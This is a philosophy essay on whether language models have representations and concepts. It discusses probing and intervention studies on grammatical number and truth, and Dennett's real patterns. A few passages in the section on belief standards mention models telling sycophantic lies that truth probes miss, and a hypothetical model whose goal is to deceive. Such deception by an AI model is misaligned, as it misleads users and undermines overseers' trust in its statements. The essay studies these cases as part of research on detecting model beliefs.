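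Most teleosemantic theories do not require this. Dretske relied on conditioning, and Justin Garson counts a process as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that learning is sufficient on some of the most prominent theories. These theories do require that the past effects of a disposition explain why the system still has it. The rule for changing v meets this requirement, because v grows or shrinks according to what happened when the state was active. A connection that was useful from the start because of lucky initial values is a slightly harder case. Biologists face the same problem, and some answer that a trait keeps its function as long as selection would remove harmful changes to it. Training would similarly correct a useful connection that drifted from its value.

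Training can also produce by-products. A heart makes a sound as well as pumping blood, and the sound has no function even though evolution produced the heart. Similarly, a network's activations may separate French from English only because they carry information about individual words, each of which has its own consumers. Gradient descent produced that separation too, but it did not strengthen any connection because of it. The history of training therefore supports assigning content to a direction only where some component's response to that direction helped to reduce the error.

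## Testing whether the state can be mistaken

A state with content can be mistaken, because its content sets a condition that the state can fail to meet. A state that means "the subject is plural" is wrong when the subject is singular, and this error can explain why a network then writes "are" instead of "is". If the state merely tends to accompany plural subjects, an exception weakens the correlation but is not an error. Similarly, a puddle usually means that it has rained, but if it comes from a burst pipe, only a person who infers rain from it is mistaken.

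Exceptions alone do not show that a state is mistaken. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements an algorithm for comparing two objects, but treats one unlike pair as alike. The network also perfectly implements a second algorithm that makes an exception for that pair, and under that algorithm its response is correct. This is a form of the disjunction problem. They suggest that describing the network by the first algorithm may still explain more, either because that description is simpler or because a larger system corrects the response to that pair. A researcher who calls a state mistaken therefore needs a reason to judge it by a standard that does not include the exceptions.

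### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property Z, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject:

1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations for a given input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

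Versions of these criteria are common in philosophy, and Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Harding adds a way to test each criterion with probes. Here, a task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. The activations h carry information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) about Z, and a probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so an expected loss below H(Z) guarantees that the activations are informative.

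The other two criteria depend on how the later layers read the information, which nobody knows. Harding therefore uses a set of stand-ins, consisting of every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the later layers read Z. A researcher might include only linear probes, for example, or only the smallest ones that work. An intervention a then replaces the activations h with a(h). To test use, it has to make every stand-in g less certain about Z:

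H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

To test misrepresentation, it has to move every stand-in closer to the true label p, where KL measures the difference between two distributions:

KL(p, g(a(h))) < KL(p, g(h))

Both interventions must leave probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the first intervention makes the network's output worse "in an expected way", the network uses the information. If the second makes the output better in an expected way, the state misrepresents Z.

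Suppose the subject is singular, but a probe gives "singular" a probability of only 0.2. The KL is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. An intervention that raises the probability to 0.6 reduces the KL to 0.74 bits. If the network now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the original state misrepresented the subject's number. The requirement about expected effects excludes accidental damage. After "the man with the children", a network that no longer represents the subject's number should divide its probability between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had disturbed something else.

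Taken literally, the definition also counts some correct states as mistaken. If the probe already correctly gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, raising it to 0.95 satisfies the formula and may improve the output. Harding recommends looking at inputs on which the network fails, which reduces the problem, but a researcher should also check that the probes favoured the wrong label before the intervention.

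No experiment can try every suitable probe, or control for every other property, so Harding treats the definitions as an ideal that experiments approximate. If every intervention on one property also changes another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the state represents.

### Putting the wrong number into BERT

Grammatical number suits this kind of test because theory predicts a specific error. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes the general method of altering a network's encoding of a linguistic feature and checking whether the network's word predictions change as grammar implies. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used this method to reverse BERT's encoding of the subject's number. They hid the main verb in sentences such as "The author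 that the teachers admire is happy" and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to "is" and "are".

To find the directions that encode number, they applied Elazar and colleagues' procedure of repeated probing and removal to the activations at the subject, stopping at eight directions b₁ to b₈. They then changed the activations to

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

where λ₁ to λ₈ measure how far h lies along each direction. Setting α to 1 removes the number information, and setting it to 2 moves h to the mirror-image position. The two changes should have different effects. If number is missing, BERT should choose the right verb about half the time. If the later layers respond as though the subject had the opposite number, BERT should nearly always choose the wrong one.

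BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of cases before the intervention. After Hao and Linzen changed all positions at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6% of cases. To check for side effects, they also changed the representations of words other than nouns and verbs. Changes along the number directions did not affect BERT's predictions of those words, but changes along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8. Results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

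These figures come from α = 5, which moves the activations to the opposite side, four times as far out as they started. Ordinary text may never produce such activations. But general damage would tend to bring accuracy towards 50%, not down to 15%, and smaller values of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects. A more serious limitation is that all the sentences followed the same template, so other cues to number might matter more in ordinary text.

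### Correcting errors that arise naturally

Reversing a state shows how later layers respond to it, but not whether the network's ordinary mistakes come from wrong states. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, investigated this in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained probes to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural, and applied them while the network processed sentences in which a noun of the opposite number could come between subject and verb. A probe on the second layer's memory was 91% accurate on average for sentences the network went on to get right, and 65% accurate for those it got wrong.

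The difference was already visible at the subject, before any distracting noun. After that noun, the probes' accuracy on the failed sentences fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the information had disappeared. But a probe that does worse than chance on a question with two answers is still detecting information, which suggests that the network now encoded the wrong number. The network misrepresents number only on the second reading, since a state that carries no information about number does not represent it.

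The researchers then paused the network after the subject, shifted its activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error about whether the subject was singular or plural, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense, with little effect on predictions of other words. This is close to what Harding's test of misrepresentation requires. The correction removed about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences, and the rest may have arisen later or needed a larger correction. The researchers did not compare the correction with a shift of equal size in an unrelated direction.

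*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes intervention studies of this kind as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models still have trouble with agreement in complex sentences that people also find hard, so researchers could repeat the correction on newer models.

### A mistaken network or a mistaken probe

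If a probe classifies a singular subject as plural, either the network's state or the probe may be wrong. The network's choice of verb and its response to an intervention usually help show which.

| Verb the network prefers | Result of an intervention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "are" | Moving the state towards singular changes the verb to "is" | The state was wrong and the network used it. |
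| "are" | Moving the state towards singular changes nothing | The error arose elsewhere, or another copy of the information outweighs this one. |
| "is" | Moving the state either way changes nothing | The probe was wrong, or the network does not use this state. |
| "is" | Moving the state further towards plural changes the verb to "are" | The network uses the direction, but its boundary between singular and plural differs from the probe's. |

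A probe can also fail because the researcher fitted it at the wrong position. Hao and Linzen's intervention had no effect in layers 10 to 12 of BERT when they fitted the directions at the subject. When they fitted them at the hidden verb instead, the intervention at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%, because the information about number had moved to the verb by that stage. Without the second test, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that these layers no longer used a linear code for number.

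*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple affirmative statements and found them nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, probes in layers 4 to 10 systematically classified true statements as false and false ones as true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers more likely encode something like whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, with "not" taking effect later, than false beliefs that the network goes on to correct. If so, the state is correct about the association, and the mistake is in labelling it "truth".

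### Whether misrepresentation should be a criterion

*Representation in large language models* proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions mentions error. The paper also makes two main objections to Harding's criteria.

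One criticism of Harding's criteria is that they apply only to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she finds her way between any other two points in the city. Saying she has a map only relative to the first journey would leave out most of what the map explains. The criticism is fair if the criteria are treated as a general theory, though a researcher can reduce the problem by testing the same state on many tasks.

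The other objection is that accuracy and success do not always go together. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways can do perfectly well by staying on them. The paper concludes that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure and need not be part of a test for representation. The examples refute a simple link between accuracy and success. But they also depend on the possibility that a map is wrong about the smaller streets, so they do not refute the idea that whatever represents can misrepresent. The paper adds that knowledge is representational but cannot be false. A defender of Harding could reply that the same internal state would have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

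In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call the criterion "redundant" for their purposes, because a state that represents truth could obviously assign a claim the wrong truth value. They propose four other standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

### Standards for belief and probes for truth

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and a largely false set of beliefs could not do that. But a probe can be highly accurate without detecting truth. In earlier work, they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences to the data, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

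Such results are easier to interpret when compared with what wording alone would produce. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of statements such as "sixty is larger than fifty", without access to a network, and tested them on statements with "smaller than". They were wrong every time, because a large first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes scored 7% on this transfer in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 55% in the 70-billion version. The 7% is close to the 0% that wording alone would produce. The 55% is near chance but far above 0%, so the larger model's probe had evidently picked up something other than the wording.

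*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. If b(A) is the degree of belief in a statement A, then b(A) and b(not A) should add up to about 1, and b(A and B) should not exceed b(A). A probe that ignores "not" might give both "Paris is in France" and its negation 0.95, for a total of 1.9. Sentences with the same meaning should also receive the same score. Coherence alone is too weak, because the statements true in a novel can be as coherent as those true in reality.

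*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes transferred well between most of the domains it tested, which included definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, and on lies told in settings that reverse the usual expectations about honesty. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so a general direction exists alongside more specific ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that claims a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could appear as non-factual by the end, while unrelated general knowledge mostly stayed the same. The model may have changed its assessment of the claims, perhaps because it was playing a role, or the direction may have stopped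 tracking truth for that topic. The second possibility would violate uniformity, since Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different decoding method.

*Use* requires the state to guide the model's output as a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers move its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend something else. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammatical number, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A model whose goal is to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but it will give different answers from an honest model.

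*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that domain-specific directions steered models more effectively than general ones, so the directions that best meet the standard of use are not the most uniform. This result and the failures on some kinds of lying suggest that the models have several related states that track truth in different settings, rather than a single state that serves as belief everywhere. But truth probes might instead track how coherent or likely a statement is, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges.

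Behavioural studies provide evidence about a model as a whole, and their results would be the same whichever direction a truth probe had found. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies the standard of use by comparing the beliefs a model states with the decisions it makes in a separate context. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines models that screen for kidney disease, play the deception game Werewolf, and forecast the results of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is useful for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings.

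Herrmann and Levinstein are right that a state for truth needs no separate proof that it could be wrong, but errors are still important for establishing that it is a state for truth. They note that on any dataset with settled answers, "true" will coincide with properties such as "accepted by the scientific community". When a model shares a popular misconception, a state for truth is mistaken but a state for what most people believe is correct. Tests limited to questions the model answers correctly cannot distinguish these states.

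### Meeting the conditions of several theories

Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so one strategy is to argue that language models satisfy every major theory. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider five conditions and cite evidence for each:

- **Carrying information:** probes recovered the state of the board from a model trained on Othello games.
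- **Causing behaviour:** editing the board state that the probes had found changed the moves the model predicted.
- **Supporting familiar patterns of reasoning:** GPT-4 judged whether an object counts as a mop or a pencil much as people do.
- **Sharing the structure of what they represent:** GPT-3 could apply what it learned about the codes of some colours to others.
- **Arising through selection:** training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

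They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave it open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

The weakest step is the inference from evidence that five conditions are met separately to the conclusion that the same states meet all five. The evidence comes from different models, and often from different kinds of state within them, but several theories require one state to meet a combination of conditions. A teleosemantic theory, for instance, requires the same state to carry information and to have the function of carrying it. The argument for selection is too general to assign that function to any particular state, and without it there is no standard by which the state could be wrong. Yet Goldstein and Levinstein say they are looking for states with truth conditions, which can be true or false.

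The board-editing experiment comes closest to filling this gap, because it tests both whether a single state carries information and whether the network uses it, and the network's moves fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a Roomba robot vacuum may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree. They reply, plausibly, that language models satisfy them to a higher degree. But their conclusion is then about how much representation there is, which makes the evidence for individual states more important.

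### From a state for number to the concept of number

Suppose a state in a current model passed Harding's test for grammatical number, on varied sentences and with good controls. The state would carry information about the subject's number, later layers would use it to determine the verb's form, and its errors would explain some of the model's wrong verb forms. This would be much more than decodability, and it would be good evidence that the state has content.

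The state's exact content would be less clear. It could be "the subject is plural" or "the coming verb has a plural form", and both predict the same choice between "is" and "are". To tell these apart, a researcher could reverse the state in a sentence whose verb has only one form, such as "The author arrived", and see whether a later pronoun changes from "she" to "they". If it does, the state is about more than the verb.

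What counts as an error would also depend on the task, as in Williams's example of Poland's capital. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are missing", so a model that predicts "are" there may not be mistaken if its task is to predict what people write. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation.

Harding's criteria apply to components of a network, not to the network as a thinker. A small network could pass the test with a state that it used only to choose verbs. It could represent subjects as plural, sometimes wrongly, yet be unable to infer from "the authors arrived" that more than one person came.

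## Dennett's real patterns and concepts in language models

Harding's tests and theories of function both look for a particular state inside the network that carries a content. In *Real Patterns* (1991), by contrast, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that beliefs are real if attributing them to people captures a genuine pattern in what people do, even if nothing in the brain corresponds to any single belief. If the same is true of concepts, a language model might have the concept *French* regardless of what a probe finds. But Dennett counts a pattern as genuine if it allows a shorter description of some data, and a network's activations are data too. His argument can therefore make probes seem either irrelevant or very informative, depending on whether one looks for the pattern in the model's behavior or in its activations.

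### Six frames and a bit map

Dennett's main example is a set of six images, frames A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. It then added random noise, at levels of 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50% respectively. The bars are almost perfect in frame D and invisible in frame F, where each dot is as likely to be the wrong colour as the right one.

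Dennett denies that frame F contains hidden bars, even though the same program made all six frames, because he thinks a pattern must be something that an observer could in principle recognise. He makes this precise by counting the bits needed to send a frame to someone else. A bit map gives the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Frame D can be sent in fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and listing the dots that break it. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it".

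If a share p of the dots break the rule, the exceptions take on average at least

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Minimum bits for the exceptions | Bits left for stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

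In frame F, the rule and its exceptions take slightly more bits than the bit map, so bars are not a real pattern there. In the other frames, whether they take fewer bits depends on the code. Numbering one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so a plain list of the 90 exceptions in frame B would take about 900 bits and save nothing. The bars in frame B are still a real pattern, because a better code exists even if the sender has not thought of it.

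Frame E is a borderline case because the rule has to fit into 77 bits, which is only nine characters in a programming language that uses 8 bits per character. The rule could be that short in a language with a built-in command for stripes, but not in most languages. The choice of language matters less as the data grow, and Dennett regards each frame as showing part of a much larger body of data. A hundred frames like E would leave about 7,700 bits for the same rule. According to Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, the choice also matters little if the language is simple enough.

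Dennett argues that giving each frame a name, such as "F", and sending only the name would not always shorten the message. A general naming system needs a name for each of the 2^900 possible frames, so the longest names would be as long as the bit map.

### From gliders to beliefs

The next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule and the starting position determine everything that happens.

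Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who has spotted a glider can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along, if nothing gets in its way. Making the same prediction by applying the rule to every cell of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid would take 400 million calculations. No cell ever moves, so Dennett asks whether gliders really move or whether there are only moving patterns, and whether such patterns are real.

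Unlike the bars, gliders mainly reduce how much an observer has to compute. The rule and the starting position already give a very short description of the grid's whole history, so mentioning gliders does not shorten an exact description by much.

A grid of about ten trillion cells could contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict the grid's future by working out a good chess move and translating it back into gliders. Dennett calls this the "intentional stance", treating something as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine, but working out one chess move is far easier than calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

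Dennett thinks beliefs work the same way in people. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. Talk of beliefs and desires therefore describes a real pattern, which an observer who considered only neurons would miss.

### Between Fodor and Rorty

Dennett calls his position mild realism and places it between those of Jerry Fodor and Richard Rorty. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, which he compared to sentences in a language of thought. On this view, behaviour is like frame A, where a clean internal process produced the pattern and noise partly obscured it.

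Dennett made another set of frames to show that a clear pattern can have a messier origin. He scattered black dots around five positions in each row, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step printed bars. He and Paul Churchland suggest that language has a similar effect on beliefs, because words are discrete and so make people's states of mind look more definite than they are. Likewise, when a language model answers "yes" to the question of whether a text is French, the answer could hide activations that vary by degrees.

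Rorty thought that the patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies by contrasting them with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. People have become rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. People who use others' beliefs and desires to bet on what those others will do, however, do much better than chance.

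Churchland accepts that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well, but expects neuroscience to replace it with something better. Dennett thinks a more accurate description might be too cumbersome to use. Interpretability research could face the same trade-off, since a complete account of a model's circuits might predict its answers perfectly and still be less useful than saying the model recognises French.

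Beliefs can have effects even if they are patterns. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its lettering does. In Dennett's view, anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a cause.

### Two versions of a deflationary account

Dennett's argument is about beliefs, but it suggests a similar account of concepts. Having the concept *French* would mean that describing the system as having it predicts a lot about the system with little effort. No further fact about the inside of the system would make the description true or false. Philosophers call such accounts deflationary because they explain a puzzling property by saying there is less to it than people assume.

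The account is incomplete until we specify which data the description has to fit. These could be the network's internal states (an activation version) or its outputs (a behavioural version). A linear probe provides direct evidence about the internal states but only indirect evidence about the outputs.

### A pattern in the activations

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, so sending the activations for one text takes 65,536 bits. A 16-bit value has 65,536 possible levels. Suppose also that the values along the French direction fall within one range of 256 levels for French texts and within another for all other texts. One bit then specifies the range and 8 bits specify the level within it, for a total of 9 bits instead of 16. The weights that define the direction take another 65,536 bits, but they are sent only once and each text saves 7 bits, so the new description becomes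 shorter than the bit map after about 9,400 texts.

The activations would then contain a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, even though it shortens their description by only about 0.01%. This small share is no objection because, as Suñé and Martínez point out, most patterns in science describe only part of the data. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA in which one particular pair of letters is unusually common, although knowing where these stretches are is not enough to reconstruct the genome.

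It is less clear that this is a pattern of *French*, because the code only records whether a value lies in the upper or lower range. Suñé and Martínez note that compressibility shows that a dataset has patterns but does not determine whether any given thing is one of them. If the data also include the texts, a recipient who has them and can recognise French could work out the range without being told, which saves one more bit per text. The pattern therefore lies in how the activations relate to the texts, not in the activations alone.

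In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse proposes judging a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having it. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. A linear probe is such a program, since it needs only 4,096 weights and a threshold to turn activations into "French" or "not French". A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units would need more than four million weights. On this view, a linear probe's success is itself evidence that the pattern is there. The criterion also counts against contrived maps that match a network to any algorithm, because they store a separate answer for every case and so need a long program.

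This is probably the best argument that a probe reveals something about the network and not just about the researcher's skill at fitting classifiers. Description-length probing already measures something close to what Millhouse requires. But a short interpretation of one layer covers very little of what people mean by having a concept. A more faithful interpretation would also cover later processing, for instance by mapping later states to "continue in French" or "translate this into English". If a short program could do all of that, and its results still held when researchers altered the states, the case that the network has a concept would be much stronger.

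### A pattern in the behaviour

Dennett himself looks for beliefs in observable behaviour. For language models, this means asking whether "it has the concept *French*" is a more efficient way to predict what a model will write than listing its response to each prompt separately. From that description, we might predict that the model will continue French text in French, translate into French on request, and correctly identify which of several passages is French.

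On this version, a probe can succeed on a network that lacks the concept. If an engineer set every weight in the unembedding of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, all tokens would have the same probability after every text, so there would be no pattern in the output to describe. The first layer would be unchanged, so a probe there would recognise French as well as before.

A successful probe is not necessary for having a concept either, since separate word associations could produce the same behaviour. Dennett compares good rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics. Natural selection made the shape of a bird's wing conform to these principles, and no part of the bird has to represent them. Training could similarly make a model's answers conform to a concept that no internal state represents.

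The obvious objection is that if only behaviour matters, a lookup table that gives the same outputs as a real model has every concept the model has. A defender can reply that no such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that could be built must therefore produce its answers much more compactly, so its behaviour is good evidence of efficient internal organisation. This reply makes the table less of a practical concern but doesn't remove the disagreement, because anyone who thinks the imaginary table would lack concepts must think that the organisation matters in itself, and not only as the usual source of the behaviour.

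### Grammar as a real pattern

In a closely related debate among linguists and philosophers about grammar, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models learn genuine linguistic structure. They regard categories such as "subject" as real patterns in Dennett's sense, in both people and models.

The comparison with noisy frames fits their evidence well. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55. The first is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Grammar is one of several influences on a sentence's probability, so researchers have to hold the others constant to see its effect. When they did this for subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all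 but a few cases.

Nefdt and Ladyman (2026), in *The language of real patterns*, reply that Futrell and Mahowald have not explained where these patterns are. They could be regularities in the sentences people produce or structures in those people's minds. A model trained to predict the next token might capture the regularities without sharing the mental structures. Nefdt and Ladyman also think the analogy with the Game of Life supports the opposite conclusion. In Conway's game, complicated objects emerge from simple, exact rules. Formal grammar also consists of exact rules, so it would correspond to the rule for cells and not to the gliders.

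In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that beliefs are a better analogy than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. In the same way, linguistic theory could be a simple and accurate description of a messy brain or network.

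This is a good answer to the point about Conway's game, since Dennett's criterion doesn't require the lower level to be simple. It only partly answers the question of where the pattern is located. A pattern that does not map neatly onto any one mechanism is easiest to understand as a pattern in behaviour, but Futrell and Mahowald also cite findings about internal states, using probes and interventions as evidence that models represent hierarchical structure. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about the models in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. They argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they capture its "modal structure", roughly what is possible and what would happen in other circumstances, even if they do not reveal the mechanisms behind it.

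Raphaël Millière wants to make a stronger claim about what happens inside the network. In *Keeping it real* (2026), he objects that "real pattern" is a deliberately generous term that covers many stable statistical regularities. Linguistic theories traditionally describe procedures for building and transforming sentence structures, and a network either follows such a procedure or does not. He therefore proposes treating algorithms as a special class of real patterns that must pass the swap tests of causal abstraction on new kinds of sentence as well as familiar ones.

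Futrell and Mahowald share Millière's enthusiasm for such experiments but expect less tidy results. They note that a flexible enough method can find structure that is not there, and suggest that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithm a network uses. For grammatical number, the existing evidence supports Millière's view, since Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs by reversing its encoding of the subject's number. A corresponding algorithm for *French* is harder to see, because that concept has no short list of correct consequences.

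### Whether too many patterns count as real

Philosophers have extended Dennett's idea well beyond beliefs. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman describes its use for emergent entities in many sciences. This wider use makes it more important that Dennett's criterion for real patterns rule some patterns out. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that it rules out none, and that if any pattern in a dataset is real, all of them are.

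His argument begins with a fact about arithmetic. For any dataset E and any pattern A of the same length, there is a remainder R such that

E = A + R

Every dataset therefore contains every pattern, with some amount of noise. Scientists often find several of these patterns informative at once, so variation that is noise for one purpose can be evidence for another. For example, sea level measurements show a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator because the Earth rotates, broad hills and valleys because gravity varies, and differences of 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal because of tides, currents and other local causes.

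McAllister then rejects both tests he finds in Dennett's paper, prediction and economy. He argues that a pattern that predicts badly still appears in the new data, only with more noise, and that any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. Against economy, he imagines that a structure in the world always contributes a pattern P to the data, while another pattern, Q, has no cause. In one experiment, P gives the shortest description. An experimenter could then change the other causes at work, altering the noise until Q gave a shorter description than P. The test would now favour Q, even though the structure behind P would be just as real as before.

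This argument is strong against using compression to find out what causes the data, but weaker against Dennett, who accepts the result that McAllister finds unacceptable. The same program printed frame F and the other frames, yet Dennett denies that frame F contains bars. For him, whether a pattern is real depends on the data, not on the process that produced them.

The economy requirement also rules out many supposed patterns. There are fewer than 2^800 descriptions shorter than 800 bits, so in any given language, fewer than one in 2^100 of all possible 900-bit frames can have a description that saves more than 100 bits. The same reasoning rules out the worst abuses of probing. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can reproduce the results of 4,000 coin tosses, but no code can send those results in noticeably fewer than 4,000 bits on average. Specifying the probe's weights must therefore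 take about as many bits as listing the results.

Patterns that save bits but seem artificial are harder cases. Suppose one activation is 1 for French texts and another is 1 for formal texts, and each is otherwise 0. Their sum exceeds one half exactly when a text is French or formal, so a linear probe can detect "French or formal" perfectly. A network with 1,000 independent features like these would have 499,500 patterns of the form "A or B". If each counted as a concept, saying that the network has the concept *French* would mean very little.

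In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude redundant patterns. On their definition, a real pattern must support predictions and have an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a compact description to the data, so this condition reflects the computation avoided by using gliders to make predictions. In addition, no other real pattern of lower logical depth can make the same predictions possible. McAllister objects that the definition would leave at most one real pattern in each dataset and relies on current physics to determine which computing devices are possible.

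Suñé and Martínez agree with the aim but argue that the definition fails to achieve it. Their alternative uses conditional complexity, K(S|T), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given T as input. Given the labels for "French" and "formal", a very short program outputs the labels for "French or formal", so the third pattern adds almost no information.

Redundancy alone does not always show which patterns to keep. "Match", which is true of formal French and informal English, can replace "formal" without loss. The activations can help us choose between them. If the network has one activation for French and one for formal, a linear probe on these two can find either pattern but not "match". Interpreting the network in terms of French and formality then takes a shorter program, which is a reason to prefer those two patterns. The identifiability theorems could not supply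 this reason, but it concerns only how the network arranges its information. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), the philosopher of physics David Wallace also doubts that compression can settle everything. He concludes that real patterns explain only part of how descriptions at different scales fit together, and looks to mathematical structure for the rest.

### Being useful to an observer

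A different objection is that a description may be useful to the person who gives it without revealing anything about what the described system possesses. The researcher fits the probe, reads the score and benefits from the shorter description, while the network gains nothing.

Part of the objection misunderstands Dennett's criterion, which requires that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone uses it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates the parts of the view that depend on an observer from those that do not. How accurately a given program describes the data is a mathematical fact. Observers' goals and limits, such as how much detail they will give up for speed, affect only which description is best for them.

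He illustrates the trade-off with the string 0110111001101110. If we count one bit for each digit in a repeated block and one for each error, repeating "01" eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10 bits, and copying out the whole string takes 16. Gładziejewski compares only these three, and the second is the best. But the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, a description that takes 8 bits, leaves no errors, and fitted the string just as well before anyone noticed it.

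The rest of the objection is harder to answer. An ellipse describes a planet's orbit very economically, and the pattern would be there without astronomers, but the planet does not have the concept of an ellipse. A printed page is even more like a layer of activations. A short program that counts words such as "le", "est" and "dans" can determine whether the page is in French, so the page has the pattern by Millhouse's criterion, but it would be absurd to say that the page has the concept *French*. Describing something *using* a concept is different from describing it *as having* the concept, and a probe does only the first.

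The activation version therefore fails as an account of what it is to have a concept, unless it requires much more than a readable layer. The behavioural version does better because it tests the description "this system has the concept". To pass, that description must also predict enough to justify its added complexity. The language classifier fastText labels French passages correctly, but "it has the concept *French*" predicts its output no better than "it labels texts by language", so the simpler description is enough. That description would miss most of what a chatbot does with French, so there is more reason to attribute the concept to a chatbot. Compression alone does not determine how much more a system must do before the attribution is worthwhile, because that depends on what the attribution is supposed to predict.

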